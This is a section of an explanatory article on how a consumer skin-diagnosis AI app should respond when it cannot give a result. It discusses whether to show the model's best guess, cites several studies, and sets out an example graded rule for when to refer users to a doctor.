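### Should the app show its best guess as well?

People dislike bare refusals and may turn to a less careful app, so a best guess could keep them reading long enough to see the advice. Naming a possible condition might also help them describe the problem to a doctor. Friedemann Smith and colleagues cite research in which parents reacted better when doctors expressed uncertainty by naming the most likely diagnoses than when doctors said outright that they were unsure. But a skin app, unlike a doctor, can only choose from a fixed list of conditions.

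The wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues included this combination. Their published averages imply that adding the AI's guess to the deferral note removed most of the note's benefit, leaving participants about 59% accurate, barely better than with no message.

Example pictures could make a guess even more persuasive. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that people using a skin app tended to anchor on its example images, and that the participants in California relied heavily on matching textbook pictures to their own skin. Someone with an unfamiliar tumour might decide that it looks enough like a picture of an ordinary mole.

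How often the guess would be right depends on how many of the app's users have unlisted conditions. In the earlier example with 1,000 photos and the weaker detector, the app refused 80 photos of unlisted conditions and 40 in-scope photos. If the model were 92% accurate on those 40, its guess would be right for 37 of the 120 refused users, or about 31%. If only 50 of the 1,000 users had unlisted conditions, the guess would be right for about 65% of refused users. A developer whose users mostly have common conditions could therefore make a reasonable case for showing the guess.

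Even then, the benefit of showing a guess seems too small for the risk. In the Google experiment, seeing the correct condition name barely improved people's choice of next step, while a wrong but reassuring name could keep someone with cancer from seeing a doctor. The app should therefore withhold its guess when the familiarity check fails. If only the confidence check fails, the right condition is more likely to be on the list, so the app can show the conditions that look alike and give the advice for the most dangerous one.

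An app could also use its guess without displaying it. If the model's guess for an unfamiliar photo was melanoma, the message could set a shorter deadline for seeing a doctor, but a guess of "ordinary mole" would never lengthen the deadline. This rule is untested, and users who learned that some people get a more urgent message could take the standard one as good news. The standard deadline therefore has to be safe by itself.

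### Should everyone without a result see a doctor?

Sending every refused user to a doctor is the simplest rule, and it fits what the public seems to care about most. University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a study in which more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members of the public chose between AI skin cancer tools with different characteristics. Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, especially GPs. Participants also wanted developers to build and test the tools on a wide range of skin tones.

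Participants preferred tools that clinicians use in GP practices to tools that patients use at home. The lead author's thesis, *The application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the triage of suspicious skin*, calls this somewhat surprising and links it to people's wish to keep a human involved. An app that refers the cases it can't judge to a clinician would partly meet that wish. But participants also valued a low rate of false alarms, and the university's list of characteristics doesn't include how often a tool declines to answer. The study therefore can't show how many needless appointments people would accept to find one more cancer.

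The Hospitalist reports that researchers used Dutch insurance records to compare 18,960 SkinVision users with 56,880 non-users. The users were more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or precancer, but also with a benign growth or mole. People already worried about a spot may be more likely to use the app, so it may not have caused all of the difference. Sending every refused user to a doctor would probably have a similar effect, finding some cancers early but adding many appointments for harmless spots.

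Rashes and moles also need different rules. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a test of the consumer app Aysa in India found a top-three sensitivity of 86.1% across 12 categories of skin disease, but at most 10% for malignant tumours. Doctors often wait to see whether a minor illness clears up, as long as they give safety-net advice, but waiting is much riskier with a mole that could be a melanoma.

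Several people in the interview study by Jones and colleagues proposed a middle category for borderline cases, and one suggested testing these again after six months. Retesting could work for a mole the app can assess, but it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar one, because the app would probably still be unable to assess it six months later. A nurse practitioner suggested involving a clinician whenever the AI's confidence was below 70%, but called that number arbitrary.

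The table sets out a graded rule. All of it is inferred, and the deadlines are examples.

| Why there is no result | No warning signs | Bleeding, rapid change or another warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable photo | Two retakes, then a clinician | Doctor this week, or sooner for an emergency sign |
| Not a picture of skin | Another picture, or a doctor this week if it does show skin | The same as for an unusable photo |
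| Unfamiliar rash | Pharmacist or doctor if it isn't clearing after a week | Same-day or emergency care, depending on the sign |
| Unfamiliar mole or lump | Doctor within two weeks | Doctor this week |

Suppose 220 people first get no result, 100 because of a blurred photo, 60 because of an unfamiliar rash and 60 because of an unfamiliar mole, and none has a warning sign. Sending them all to a doctor would mean 220 appointments. Under the graded rule, two retakes might fix 75 of the blurred photos, and half of the rashes might clear within a week. That leaves 25 people with unusable photos, 30 with rashes and 60 with moles, or 115 appointments, ignoring any retakes that fail a later check. But the 30 people whose rashes persist would wait a week longer, and a few could have something serious despite having no warning sign.

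A developer who thinks delay is unacceptable could send everyone with a rash to a pharmacist or a telephone advice line first. This would also help people who can't easily see a doctor. The dermatologist Justin Ko told The Hospitalist that setting the bar too high for diagnostic AI tools also has risks, because even imperfect ones can help people get care.

The choice between these rules depends on how many people follow the advice, which developers can measure. In the same article, the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou argued that companies need good consumer studies before release, including data on how often people seek care after a worrying result. Such studies could also follow the people who got no result, but their diagnoses may be hard to collect. The team behind MoleMapper, an app for tracking moles, found that many users never sent in details of their biopsy reports. A company would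 probably need to arrange access to medical records, with users' consent, before the study began.
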